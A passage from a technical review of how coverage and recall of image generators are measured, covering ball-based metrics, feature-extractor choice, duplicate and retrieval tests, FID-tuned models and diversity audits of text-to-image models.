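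Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They answer three objections. The first is that toy data are unrealistic. They reply that toy data can isolate a single fault, and that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that every score fails many of them. The third is that an imperfect score can still be useful. They agree, but say that its users need to know which faults affect their own data.

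The second objection has since gained some force. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, reran the benchmark and got seven different verdicts because the random seeds changed between sessions. They also dispute the check with invented clusters. The generated sample always has 1,000 points, so every point in an invented cluster leaves one fewer for the real clusters, and a score sensitive to frequency ought to fall. The individual failures are therefore more informative than the totals, which are a poor way to rank the scores. Recall still fails on thinned modes, as Naeem and colleagues had found independently.

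### Why removing images can raise recall

More surprisingly, recall can rise when generated images are removed. *M3-Score*, the paper on radiology generators, started with 500 real brain scans and 500 from a diffusion model, then discarded 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the generated ones. It computed recall and coverage from the features at each of the 12 layers of a network trained on medical images. Recall tended to rise at every layer as more scans were discarded. At the fourth layer, it rose from 0.086 with all the generated scans to 0.308 with a fifth of them, while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

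This happens because of the radii, as in the last row of the line example. Recall takes its radii from the generated sample, so thinning that sample moves each image's neighbours farther away and enlarges the remaining balls, which can then take in more real images than the removed balls did. Coverage takes its radii from the real sample, which has not changed. Removing a generated image can only empty real balls, so coverage had to fall or stay level at all 12 layers, and the experiment could only measure the size of any drop.

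The scans were discarded at random, so the generated sample shrank and every kind of scan became scarcer. *M3-Score* describes this as mode dropping, but a generator that drops modes can still produce any number of images. It crowds them into the remaining modes, which tends to make the balls smaller. When Naeem and colleagues deleted whole clusters and kept the sample size fixed, recall fell. The brain-scan result is therefore strong evidence against comparing recall scores from samples of different sizes, but much weaker evidence that recall rises when a generator drops modes.

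### Repairs: clipping and matching

Coverage avoids the problem with generated outliers, but a single generated image is enough to cover a real ball, and one image can lie in many balls. Density has a related weakness, because a few unusual real images can inflate it. Salvy and colleagues describe an older generator trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. It had the highest density of the 13 generators they compared, 2.47. Four real photographs, including one of a nearly uniform grey ship, were so far from their neighbours that each of their balls held more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images, while 48,373 of the real balls held none.

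Clipped Density caps the radius of the ball around each real image at the median radius, and caps each generated image's contribution at 1. It then divides the result by the score that real images get when compared with each other. With these changes, the score of 2.47 drops to 0.00.

Clipped Coverage keeps the same radii but counts how many generated images each real ball contains, up to k. A ball with one generated image at k = 5 contributes 0.2 instead of 1, so modes that the generator covers only thinly lower the score. The raw average still does not fall linearly as a generator gets worse, so Salvy and colleagues calibrated it. They derived the expected score when a given share of the generated images come from the real distribution and the rest are useless, then used that relationship to convert any raw score into an equivalent share of good images. In a test that mixed ImageNet photographs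 with noise, the converted score fell linearly.

A Clipped Coverage of 0.4 means that the generated set covers the real one as well as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise would, not that 40% of the generated images are good. Clipped Coverage passes 14 of the 30 criteria in the benchmark by Räisä and colleagues, only one more than ordinary coverage. Salvy and colleagues consider some of the failures unwarranted, including one where it scored 0.947 and needed 0.95 to pass.

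*CADMA* (November 2026) goes further by matching each real image with at most one generated image inside its ball, and using each generated image at most once. The main score is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real images. The method caps each ball's radius at the average radius to limit the effect of outliers.

If the six real points in the line example stay the same and the generator produces 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 11, five samples fall in the left cluster and one in the right. Every real ball contains a generated point if its edge counts as inside, so ordinary coverage is 1.00. Matching can pair all three real points on the left but only one on the right, so matched coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. *CADMA* measures mode dropping as the gap between the two scores, which is 0.33 here. Two generated points on the left are inside real balls but unmatched, so the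 mode-collapse score is also 0.33. If the generator moved its last point to the left cluster too, matched coverage would fall to 0.50. The mode-dropping score would fall to zero because it excludes real images with nothing nearby, so it has to be read alongside matched coverage.

*M3-Score* unintentionally shows why matching matters. When it replaced 10% of the 500 generated brain scans with near-copies of scans in the reference set, ordinary coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.674. The 50 near-copies covered about 145 more real scans. A generator that has memorised part of the reference set can therefore also get an inflated coverage score.

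*CADMA* compared nine scores on data with a known answer. In one test, two sets of CIFAR-10 photographs began with equal numbers from ten classes, and photographs from one class gradually replaced the other nine in the "generated" set. The paper took the correct score to be the overlap between the two class distributions, which falls from 1 to 0.1. Across four tests of this general kind, the average error was 0.027 for matched coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped Coverage was slightly more accurate than matched coverage in one of the four. This choice of target favours matched coverage and Clipped Coverage because they are designed to estimate overlap. A perfect measure of support would stay at 1 until a class vanished. Overlap is the better target for judging whether a generator makes things about as often as they occur.

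Neither repair fully separates coverage from fidelity. *CADMA* measured a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at two strengths of classifier-free guidance. Raising the strength from 1.5 to 4 should reduce variety, and the mode-collapse score rose from 0.042 to 0.145. But matched coverage also rose, from 0.786 to 0.826. Stronger guidance made individual images more realistic, so more of them fell inside the balls around real images, and this outweighed the effect of generated images crowding together. Salvy and colleagues saw something similar when they restricted StyleGAN to its more typical bedrooms. Clipped Coverage first rose, because common kinds of bedroom became better covered, and fell only when the restriction became severe. A generator's overall coverage can therefore rise while it loses some of its rarer images.

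### The choice of features

All these scores depend on distances between feature vectors, and different extractors give different distances. If an extractor gives a dog the same vector from the front and from behind, no score computed from these vectors can detect that a generator never shows dogs from behind. The Inception extractor was trained to tell ImageNet classes apart, a task that rewards ignoring viewpoint.

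Naeem and colleagues found that features learned from ImageNet work poorly on images unlike photographs. They used VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, to evaluate generated spectrograms (pictures of sound) of people speaking the digits zero to nine. VGG16 gave a recall of 0.029 and a coverage of 0.020, even though the recordings covered a range of digits. On the same generated spectrograms, a network of the same design with random weights and 64 output features gave a recall of 0.572 and a coverage of 0.653.

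For natural images, many researchers have moved from Inception to DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Both Salvy and colleagues and *CADMA* use it, following a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues that compared scores with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. Salvy and colleagues found that Clipped Coverage correlates with the error rates from that study at above 0.8 on three datasets, but not significantly on a fourth, which consists of faces. This supports using DINOv2 to measure realism, but it only weakly supports any measure of coverage, because people were judging single images.

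Specialised features can help with specialised images. *M3-Score* tested how well features from different networks separated real brain scans from scans generated by its diffusion model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on radiology images scored 0.819, compared with 0.555 for Inception and 0.582 for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. But training on medical images doesn't always produce better features. *M3-Score* cites an earlier comparison by Woodland and colleagues, covering 16 generators and four kinds of medical image, in which ImageNet features agreed with experts better than features from other networks trained on the same radiology collection.

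Even with the same extractor, measured coverage depends on the layer used. When *M3-Score* discarded 80% of its generated scans, coverage fell by 0.376 at the first layer but by only 0.038 at the tenth. Salvy and colleagues consider the choice of extractor an open question. A coverage gap is more convincing if it persists under several unrelated extractors than if it appears under only one.

### Sample size and settings

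The number of images also changes the scores. By Naeem and colleagues' formula, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of about 0.97 at k = 5 with equal numbers of real and generated images. With half as many generated images as real ones, expected coverage is about 0.87, and with twice as many it is above 0.99. An unchanged generator can therefore appear to improve when someone draws more images from it.

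FID depends on sample size too. In *M3-Score*, it varied by a factor of 2.5 as the number of brain scans changed twentyfold. Räisä and colleagues found that all 12 of their scores changed with sample size, many even at around 10,000 points. Random variation is a smaller problem in large samples. Salvy and colleagues report that the standard deviation of Clipped Coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is below 0.01 at 50,000 images.

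Researchers also choose different values of k. The usual setting for recall is k = 3 with 50,000 images in each sample, while *CADMA* uses k = 70 in most of its tests and k = 20 for its large comparisons of generators. A larger k makes the balls larger and usually raises the scores. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable unless the extractor, reference set, both sample sizes and k match.

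### What a recall of 0.6 means

An image generator has a recall of 0.6 when 60% of the real images in the reference set have feature vectors inside at least one ball drawn around a generated image. This does not imply that the generator misses 40% of the kinds of image that exist.

Interpreting a coverage score starts with the score that real images would get. Replacing the generated images with a second real sample of the same size gives this ceiling, which for recall can be far below 1. It was 0.67 for identical bell curves in a test by Naeem and colleagues, and 0.78 in a similar test by Salvy and colleagues with 32 dimensions. A recall of 0.6 is nearly as good as possible if the ceiling is 0.67, but if the ceiling is 0.95, it means the generator misses a large part of the reference set.

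Even then, the score may be too high or too low. Malformed images can inflate it, and an effect as large as the one for StyleGAN bedrooms would raise a recall of 0.52 to 0.60. The score may be too low if a generator makes every kind of image but gives them all the same slight artefact, which can shift its vectors away from the real ones and leave many real images uncovered. Low precision alongside low recall is a sign that this may be happening.

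A coverage figure can also mislead without the name of the score, because different scores can give different values for the same images. Salvy and colleagues computed several scores on the same 50,000 faces generated by a latent diffusion model, using the same features. Recall was 0.40, recall cover 0.46, coverage 0.58 and probabilistic recall 0.69.

A recall of 0.6 gives almost no information about rare images. If a type of image makes up one in 1,000 reference images, those images can change recall or coverage by at most 0.001, whether the generator makes that type perfectly or never. Salvy and colleagues saw Clipped Coverage fall when they added a few truck photographs to the real set only, but they had kept everything else fixed. In a comparison of two generators, other differences would hide such a small change. Recall also doesn't measure how often the generator makes each type of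 image it can produce, since recall may barely move while one mode grows to 90% of the output.

Comparing two generators' recall is safer than interpreting a single score. If they score 0.6 and 0.4 with the same reference set, extractor, sample sizes and k, the first probably reaches more of the reference set, especially if its coverage is also higher and the precision scores are similar. Finding out what is missing requires looking at the uncovered images. *CADMA* did this for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and found roosters and old-fashioned aircraft among them.

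## What generators miss on standard image datasets

The earliest direct evidence of missing images came from GANs. One study counted duplicates, and another looked for objects that generated scenes left out.

### Counting duplicates

A group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many different images a generator makes. If it picks at random from N equally likely images, duplicates become likely once a batch contains about √N images.

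Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, built a test on this idea. They generated batches of s images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye. If about half the batches contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² different images. (The exact figure is nearer 0.7s², but the test gives only an order of magnitude anyway.)

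The birthday paradox test estimates how many different images a generator can produce from how large a batch must be before it is likely to contain near-duplicates. One test used GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. With DCGAN, a standard early design, batches of 400 contained near-identical faces at least half the time, which implies fewer than 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, a GAN with a second network that maps images back to random numbers, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. Variety also differed between classes. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 500 pictures of ships to produce a duplicate but only 50 of frogs, which suggests about 2,500 different frogs, compared with 6,000 in the dataset.

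The training images closest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so these GANs were not simply copying. Widening the discriminator made DCGAN's faces more varied, almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, until the gains levelled off. This fits Arora and colleagues' theory that a generator needs only enough variety to fool a discriminator of a given size.

The test's main weakness is its assumption that all images are equally likely. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and spreads the rest of its output over billions of others, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice. The formula would then give a total of about 400 images. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and reply that producing one image so often would itself be a failure. The test also needs images sharp enough for a person to judge, so it did not work on variational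 autoencoders, an older type of generator, whose faces were too blurry. For a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs shared a pattern of noise, which appeared in 43 of 900 images.

### Objects left out of scenes

Counting duplicates doesn't show which images are missing. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 object types, and compared the average area of each type in 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 training photographs. A GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. A GAN of the same design trained on bedrooms left out objects including people, lamps, cushions and carpets.

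Better GANs came closer to matching the area that each type of object covers in real images. For bedroom images, applying the FID formula to these areas gave a distance of 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

A low count of people could mean that the GAN leaves them out, or draws them so badly that the labelling network doesn't recognise them. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching the whole 15-layer network worked poorly, so they searched only its later layers. Those layers can produce every picture the full generator can, plus others, so if they can't produce a picture, neither can the full generator. When the photograph showed a church with a large human figure in front, the closest picture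 had the church but no figure, not even a blurred or distorted one.

The search might miss an image that the GAN can generate. This is less likely because the method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, but it could still happen with real photographs.

GAN training tends to penalise generators more for producing unrealistic images than for leaving things out, which may explain why they omit people. A picture of a church looks more realistic with nobody outside than with a malformed person in front.

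### Matching generated images to training images

Diffusion models can also generate repetitive images, even though they are trained without a discriminator. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this repetition in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, using the coupon collector problem. Someone who buys 100 random trading cards and gets many repeats can conclude that the series is small. Here each training image is a card, and each generated image counts as a draw of the training image nearest to it in feature space.

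If a generator draws all N training images equally often, the expected share that it has drawn at least once after n draws is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^n

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 50,000 draws should retrieve about 49,040 different ones, with 960 repeats. A generator that could draw only half of the training images would retrieve about 48,100, with 1,900 repeats. Dombrowski and colleagues use the observed number of different images to calculate the most likely number of training images the generator can draw. They divide this by the total number of training images to get the image retrieval score. The same calculation gives a confidence interval.

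Real photographs also fall short on this test, because too many of them share the same nearest neighbour. In one check with twice as many new photographs as training images, the new photographs retrieved 60% of the training images with Inception features and 64% with features from SwAV, a network trained without labels. Random draws would have retrieved 86%. To correct for this, Dombrowski and colleagues divide the generator's score by the score for a set of real photographs. A corrected score of 1 means the generated images are as varied as real ones by this measure.

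They checked the corrected retrieval score on real photographs with known gaps. They took 500 ImageNet images per class as the training set and 100 per class as a test set, then removed classes from the test set. With 800 of the 1,000 classes left, the ideal score was 0.8. The retrieval score closely tracked the share of remaining classes, slightly overestimating it in the middle of the range, and reached 1 when every class was present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8. Coverage levelled off at 0.97 and was much too high when few classes remained.

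They then used each of several models to generate 50,000 ImageNet pictures, spread evenly over the classes. One of the models, MAR, is autoregressive, and the others are diffusion models.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Corrected retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 26.09 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 22.15 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ADM | 6.01 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| MAR-B (smallest) | 3.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
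| MAR-H (largest) | 3.11 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| EDM2-XS (smallest) | 3.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| EDM2-XL | 2.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| EDM2-XXL (largest) | 2.87 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Larger models generally scored higher. From the smallest EDM2 model to the XL version, the retrieval score rose from 0.46 to 0.77, while recall rose by only 0.06 and FID improved by less than one point. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that even the best model properly learned only 77% of the data, no matter how many images it generates.

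### Is the share of training images retrieved a fair measure?

The 77% figure doesn't prove that the other 23% of training images are out of the generator's reach, because the score, like the birthday test, is based on the assumption that every image the generator can draw is equally likely. A generator with no support gap can also score below 100%. If it can draw every training image but draws half of them three times as often as the other half, it will produce about 25% more repeats than if it drew them all equally often, and its score will be about 80%.

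The check with missing classes also doesn't show how accurately the score measures missing variety within a class. The check removed entire classes, but the generators received every class label equally often, so most of the variety they lack must be within classes, as when a model shows nearly all its terriers in profile.

The feature extractor also heavily affects which training images a generator retrieves. Dombrowski and colleagues compared nine extractors on real photographs. Five or more gave the same nearest training image for only 3.4% of ImageNet photographs, and for almost 40% all nine gave different ones. They used SwAV because it generally matched the majority most often when there was one. The number of different training images retrieved can still be informative, but a list of the "unlearned" ones would mostly reflect the choice of extractor.

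A generator could also score well by copying. Exact copies of random training images would each retrieve their originals, and the correction would then raise the score above 1, because real photographs score below the ideal. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained a score of 1.51 on a dataset of faces with a diffusion model they built that takes the features of training images as input. Because the score can exceed 1, it is better understood as variety relative to a real sample of the same size than as a share. By this measure, EDM2-XL's images repeat roughly 1.3 times as often as real photographs do. The score also does not measure fidelity, because even a malformed picture has a nearest training image.

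Retrieval makes more sense when the training set has natural units, such as videos. EchoNet, a collection of heart ultrasounds, has 7,465 training videos, and a network trained on them can recognise whether two frames come from the same video. Using this network's features, Dombrowski and colleagues found that 1,277 real test frames retrieved 1,159 different training videos, for a score of 86% (confidence interval 75% to 100%). Frames from a video generator retrieved 692 videos, for a score of 12.3%, or 14.3% after correction. (The paper gives the number of generated frames as 1,159, but the uncorrected score would then be nearly 14%; 12.3% fits 1,277 frames.) The generated frames were clearly far less varied than the real ones, though uneven sampling could account for part of this gap too.

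### Recall in newer generators

Those scores describe models released by 2024. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents drifting models, one-step generators designed partly to avoid mode collapse. During training, each generated image is attracted to nearby real images and repelled by other generated ones, and a feature extractor determines which images count as near. The attraction and repulsion cancel when the generated and real distributions match. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters of data, a generator that started with all its samples in one cluster spread out to cover both. On ImageNet, removing the repulsion from a small model raised its FID from 8.46 to 177.

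The four final models have recall scores of 0.56 to 0.62. For comparison, Deng and colleagues list 0.28 for BigGAN-deep (a GAN from 2018), 0.53 for the later StyleGAN-XL and 0.57 for DiT-XL/2. They copied these three scores from earlier publications, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the gap between BigGAN-deep and the other models is too large to be explained by the different sources.

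DiT-XL/2's recall is 0.57 in this list but 0.34 in the retrieval study. The retrieval study also found higher precision (0.94, against 0.83 in the published results) and a much worse FID (22.15, against 2.27). Strong classifier-free guidance would produce this pattern, which LDM also shows in the retrieval study, so Dombrowski and colleagues probably sampled both models with stronger guidance than the published evaluation of DiT-XL/2 used. They also measured recall against a subset of 50,000 training images, which may account for some of the difference. If guidance is the main cause, DiT's retrieval score of 0.23 reflects an unusually strong guidance setting and does not show that DiT learned less of ImageNet than EDM2 did.

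The preferred amount of guidance can depend on the feature extractor. The larger of the two drifting models that work on compressed images had its best FID with no guidance. But when Deng and colleagues set the guidance strength to 2, a similar distance based on DINO features, which are learned without labels, improved from 143 to 97. The choice of extractor used to tune guidance may therefore affect how varied the generated images are.

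### Generators that beat real photographs on FID

For years, developers used FID mainly to compare finished models. Training on it directly seemed impractical because a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues got around this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by keeping running averages of the statistics of generated features and adjusting the generator at each step using only the newest 1,024 images. Fine-tuning with this loss brought one-step generators to an FID of 0.72, lower than the 1.68 that real validation photographs score.

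A generator that had learned the training distribution well could get a better FID on ImageNet than the validation photographs do. FID on ImageNet measures distance from the training images, and the validation photographs have a slightly different distribution, as the kayaks in the "canoe" class illustrate.

But under other extractors, generated images are still much farther from the training set than real validation photographs are. Yang and colleagues compute the same kind of distance with six extractors, divide each result by the distance for the validation photographs, and average the six ratios, so the validation photographs score 1. The table shows some of their results, all from one evaluation pipeline with 50,000 images per model.

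| Images | FID | Precision | Recall | Average ratio over six extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 8.44 |
| MAR-H | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 5.61 |
| Drifting model (latent, large) | 1.53 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 10.92 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 3.04 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 15.65 |
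| JiT-B, tuned on Inception features | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 22.48 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, tuned on three extractors | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.89 |

MAR-H has a recall of 0.62 here but 0.72 in the retrieval study, which is another reason not to compare recall between papers.

The two JiT-B rows show that a high recall can be misleading. Tuning this model on Inception features alone raised its recall from 0.50 to 0.67, just above that of the real validation photographs, but its average ratio over the six extractors worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The tuning also turned a 50-step model into a one-step model, which is a harder task. Anyone who saw only the FID, precision and recall would conclude that the tuned model matched real photographs in both realism and variety.

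Even visibly damaged images can have a low FID. In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues froze a generator and trained a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. When they tuned JiT-B on Inception features, the distance under Inception improved by 29.4% between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, while the distance under CLIP worsened by 8.5%. Their remedy adds an extractor that keeps learning to find the remaining differences between real and generated images, much like a GAN's discriminator. On larger JiT models, it reduced the average ratios by 32% to 41% compared with fixed extractors alone.

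Tuning on several extractors at once also helps. The last row of the table shows a model that Yang and colleagues tuned on Inception and two newer extractors, MAE and SigLIP2. Its ratio averages about 1.1 over these three and 2.7 over the three not used for tuning, including 5.8 under CLIP.

They also collected 2,929 votes from 17 people comparing grids of nine images. The voters preferred the tuned models to the originals, but preferred real photographs to the best generator tested. Because they were choosing the more realistic grid, their votes are evidence about fidelity, not coverage.

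### Matching one extractor and matching fourteen

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (July 2026), Feng, Li and colleagues tuned a generator on DINOv2 features alone to test whether a better extractor than Inception, an old network, would solve the problem. Measured with DINOv2, the generator's distance from the training images fell from 1.81 times that of real validation photographs to 1.01 times. Some classes improved greatly, and a generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph. But a generated typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

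This experiment uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the feature vectors onto many random lines, sorts the points along each line, and measures how far apart the sorted real and generated points are. Unlike FID, it would be well above zero for the generator that dropped four of six clusters, so FID's formula can't explain the typewriter result. DINOv2's features either don't capture the fault or give it too little weight for one bad class to change the total.

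Feng and colleagues also averaged this ratio over 14 extractors. DiT-XL/2 scored 3.98, and the best earlier generator, the tuned pMF-H, scored 2.05. Training pMF-H further on ten of the extractors, with the most weight on those where its images still differed most from real ones, lowered its score to 1.30.

The four held-out extractors give a fairer test because the generator did not train on them. Their average fell from 2.0 to 1.5, while the average over the ten training extractors fell from about 2.1 to 1.2. So the improvement carried over to the held-out extractors, but it was only about half as large.

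PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, rated the new generator's images above real photographs in 63.6% of classes. Evidently, a generator's images can be more appealing than real photographs while their distribution still differs measurably from the real one.

### What saturation means for coverage

Recall on ImageNet has little room left to improve. RAE-XL and REPA-E reach 0.67 and 0.66, the same level as real validation photographs, and unlike the models tuned with FID as a training loss, they did not train on the metric. This is good evidence that their gaps in coverage are smaller than those of the older GANs.

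High recall is weaker evidence that they produce each kind of image as often as it occurs, because recall drops very little when a kind is underrepresented. Precision gives a hint about the other generators. Real validation photographs have a precision of 0.75, meaning about a quarter of them fall outside the balls around training images. Before tuning, most of the generators in the table have a precision of about 0.8 and a recall of 0.50 to 0.63, so their pictures are more typical of the training set than real photographs are, and they cover fewer of its unusual images. Leaving out atypical pictures would produce this pattern.

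The ratios based on several extractors are far from saturated, but like FID they also rise when images are unrealistic, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining distance comes from images the generator fails to produce. Even a generator with a ratio of 1 could still miss some kinds of real images. The typewriter example shows the same problem for fidelity.

The standard sample, usually 50 images per class, is too small to reveal which uncommon subtypes a generator misses. If a subtype makes up 1% of its class, a 50-image sample from even a flawless generator has a 61% chance of not including it. Finding such gaps takes many more images per class and a way to recognise the subtype.

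## What text-to-image models leave out when the prompt does not ask for it

Class-conditional generators are fairly easy to test because ImageNet supplies a fixed list of labels and photographs for each one. Auditors of text-to-image models have to choose the prompts and the real images for comparison, usually without access to the training images, and both choices affect the result.

Audits also have to separate what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. An audit of default output alone can show that a model underrepresents some kinds of images, but not that it is unable to produce them.

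### Default variety and ability on request

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. The benchmark takes 30 everyday objects, such as tables, birds and planes, from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A language model lists a total of 494 attributes for these objects, then writes open prompts, such as "a table in a living room", and specific prompts that add an attribute, such as "a metal table in a living room". There are 930 open prompts and 14,641 specific ones. The benchmark uses 30 images for each specific prompt and the same total number of images for the open prompts.

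A second model, which answers questions about pictures, estimates the probability that an image shows, for example, a metal table. The score S for an attribute is its average probability over the images minus the average probability of the other attributes of the same type. On open prompts, the "Does-It" score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S, so 1 means every attribute is equally common. On specific prompts, the "Can-It" score is the average S of the requested attribute.

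Suppose a model's tables are clearly wooden in 90% of images, glass in 5% and metal in 5%. S is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 for wood and 0.05 − 0.475 = −0.425 for both glass and metal. The average absolute value of the three is 0.57, so the Does-It score is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. If the model draws a glass table every time a prompt requests one, its Can-It score for glass is 1.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
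|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (proprietary) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues see a trade-off in which larger models follow requests better but vary less by default. The pattern is loose, since FLUX.1-dev is the largest model but follows requests less well than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the models' Does-It scores span only 0.03. Raising the guidance strength of Flow-Int from 2 to 7.5 lowered its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802, a slightly larger change than the whole spread between models.

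By default, all four models drew mostly passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds when the prompt named them, so it underrepresents them by default rather than being unable to draw them. Naming an attribute in the prompt did not always work. Every model tended to draw blankets when the prompt asked for a bed "without blanket", Flow-Int struggled with convertible cars, and FLUX.1-dev struggled with boats on land.

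A model can get a high Does-It score without matching reality. A model that drew as many glass tables as wooden ones would score higher than one that matched the tables in real homes. Images in which no material is recognisable also raise the score, because every attribute then has a probability near zero, and this could inflate the scores of weaker models.

Teotia and colleagues also trained a version of Flow-Int only on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, and scored the training images in the same way as the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of attribute scores was 0.85, so the model's defaults mostly followed its training data. Flying birds were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training images but the model rarely generated them unless the prompt mentioned them. Adding more photographs of flying birds might not be enough to fix this.

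### Round cookies and the captions behind them

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, looked only at defaults but covered more models. It tested 12 models on 100 common concepts and about four attributes of each, such as the shape of a cookie. Half of the prompts used ordinary settings ("a cookie in a bakery") and half odd ones ("a cookie in a volcano crater"). Each model generated 600 images per concept, and GPT-4o identified the attribute in each image. In a check on 1,000 images, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters 90.2% of the time.

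The score is the entropy of the attribute's values, −Σ p log p, divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of values. It is 1 if all the values are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. The most varied models, which included Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, averaged 0.64. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47, the score of a 90/10 split between two values. For example, 98.3% of FLUX.1-dev's cookies were round. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the attributes had the same value in at least 80% of the images.

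Most real cookies are round too, so a score well below 1 may be accurate. Rassin and colleagues provide a better baseline for three of the older models, using LAION, the public web collection that supplied their training images. They selected training images whose captions mention a concept but not the attribute being measured. These images scored 0.64 or 0.65, and images that the models generated from the same captions scored 0.62 to 0.68. The total variation distance between the attribute distributions of the training and generated images was only 0.10 to 0.13. With newly written prompts, it rose to 0.17 or 0.18.

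Their explanation is that people seldom write down what they take for granted. A photograph of a round cookie gets the caption "cookie", while a star-shaped one is more likely to get "star-shaped cookie". A model that learns this pairing correctly will draw round cookies for the prompt "a cookie". This explanation fits the three models in the comparison well, but they were among the most varied of the 12, and it does not explain why FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 scored so much lower.

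### Do models exaggerate stereotypes?

The same habit in captions can make a model seem more biased than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it. If women make up G% of the generated images and T% of the training images, the amplification is

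|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Among training images for "engineer", 25% showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. The training images were therefore 25 points from an even split and the generated images 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, but it shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike, which weakens the evidence that the model exaggerates stereotypes.

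| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| All sampled captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the LAION sample, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose 20 of 100 pictured mechanics are women. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men will have captions that leave gender out, so women make up about 10% of that group. A model that has learned these captions perfectly will draw women about 10% of the time for "a mechanic". An auditor who compares that with the 20% in all 100 pictures will conclude that the model has halved women's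 share.

Some amplification may remain, since it was 2.05 points when the prompts were training captions that did not mention gender. Prompt wording also changed the gender balance, with "A portrait photo of an attorney" giving mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" giving mostly women. The averages don't describe every occupation because Seshadri and colleagues left out those whose skew reversed between training and generation.

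Their reply mainly changes the explanation for the imbalance. Someone who fills a dataset by typing "an engineer" 1,000 times will still get about 100 women, even if the model has learned its captions faithfully. The reply also suggests that part of the remedy is to change how people write captions and prompts.

### What longer prompts restore, and what they cost

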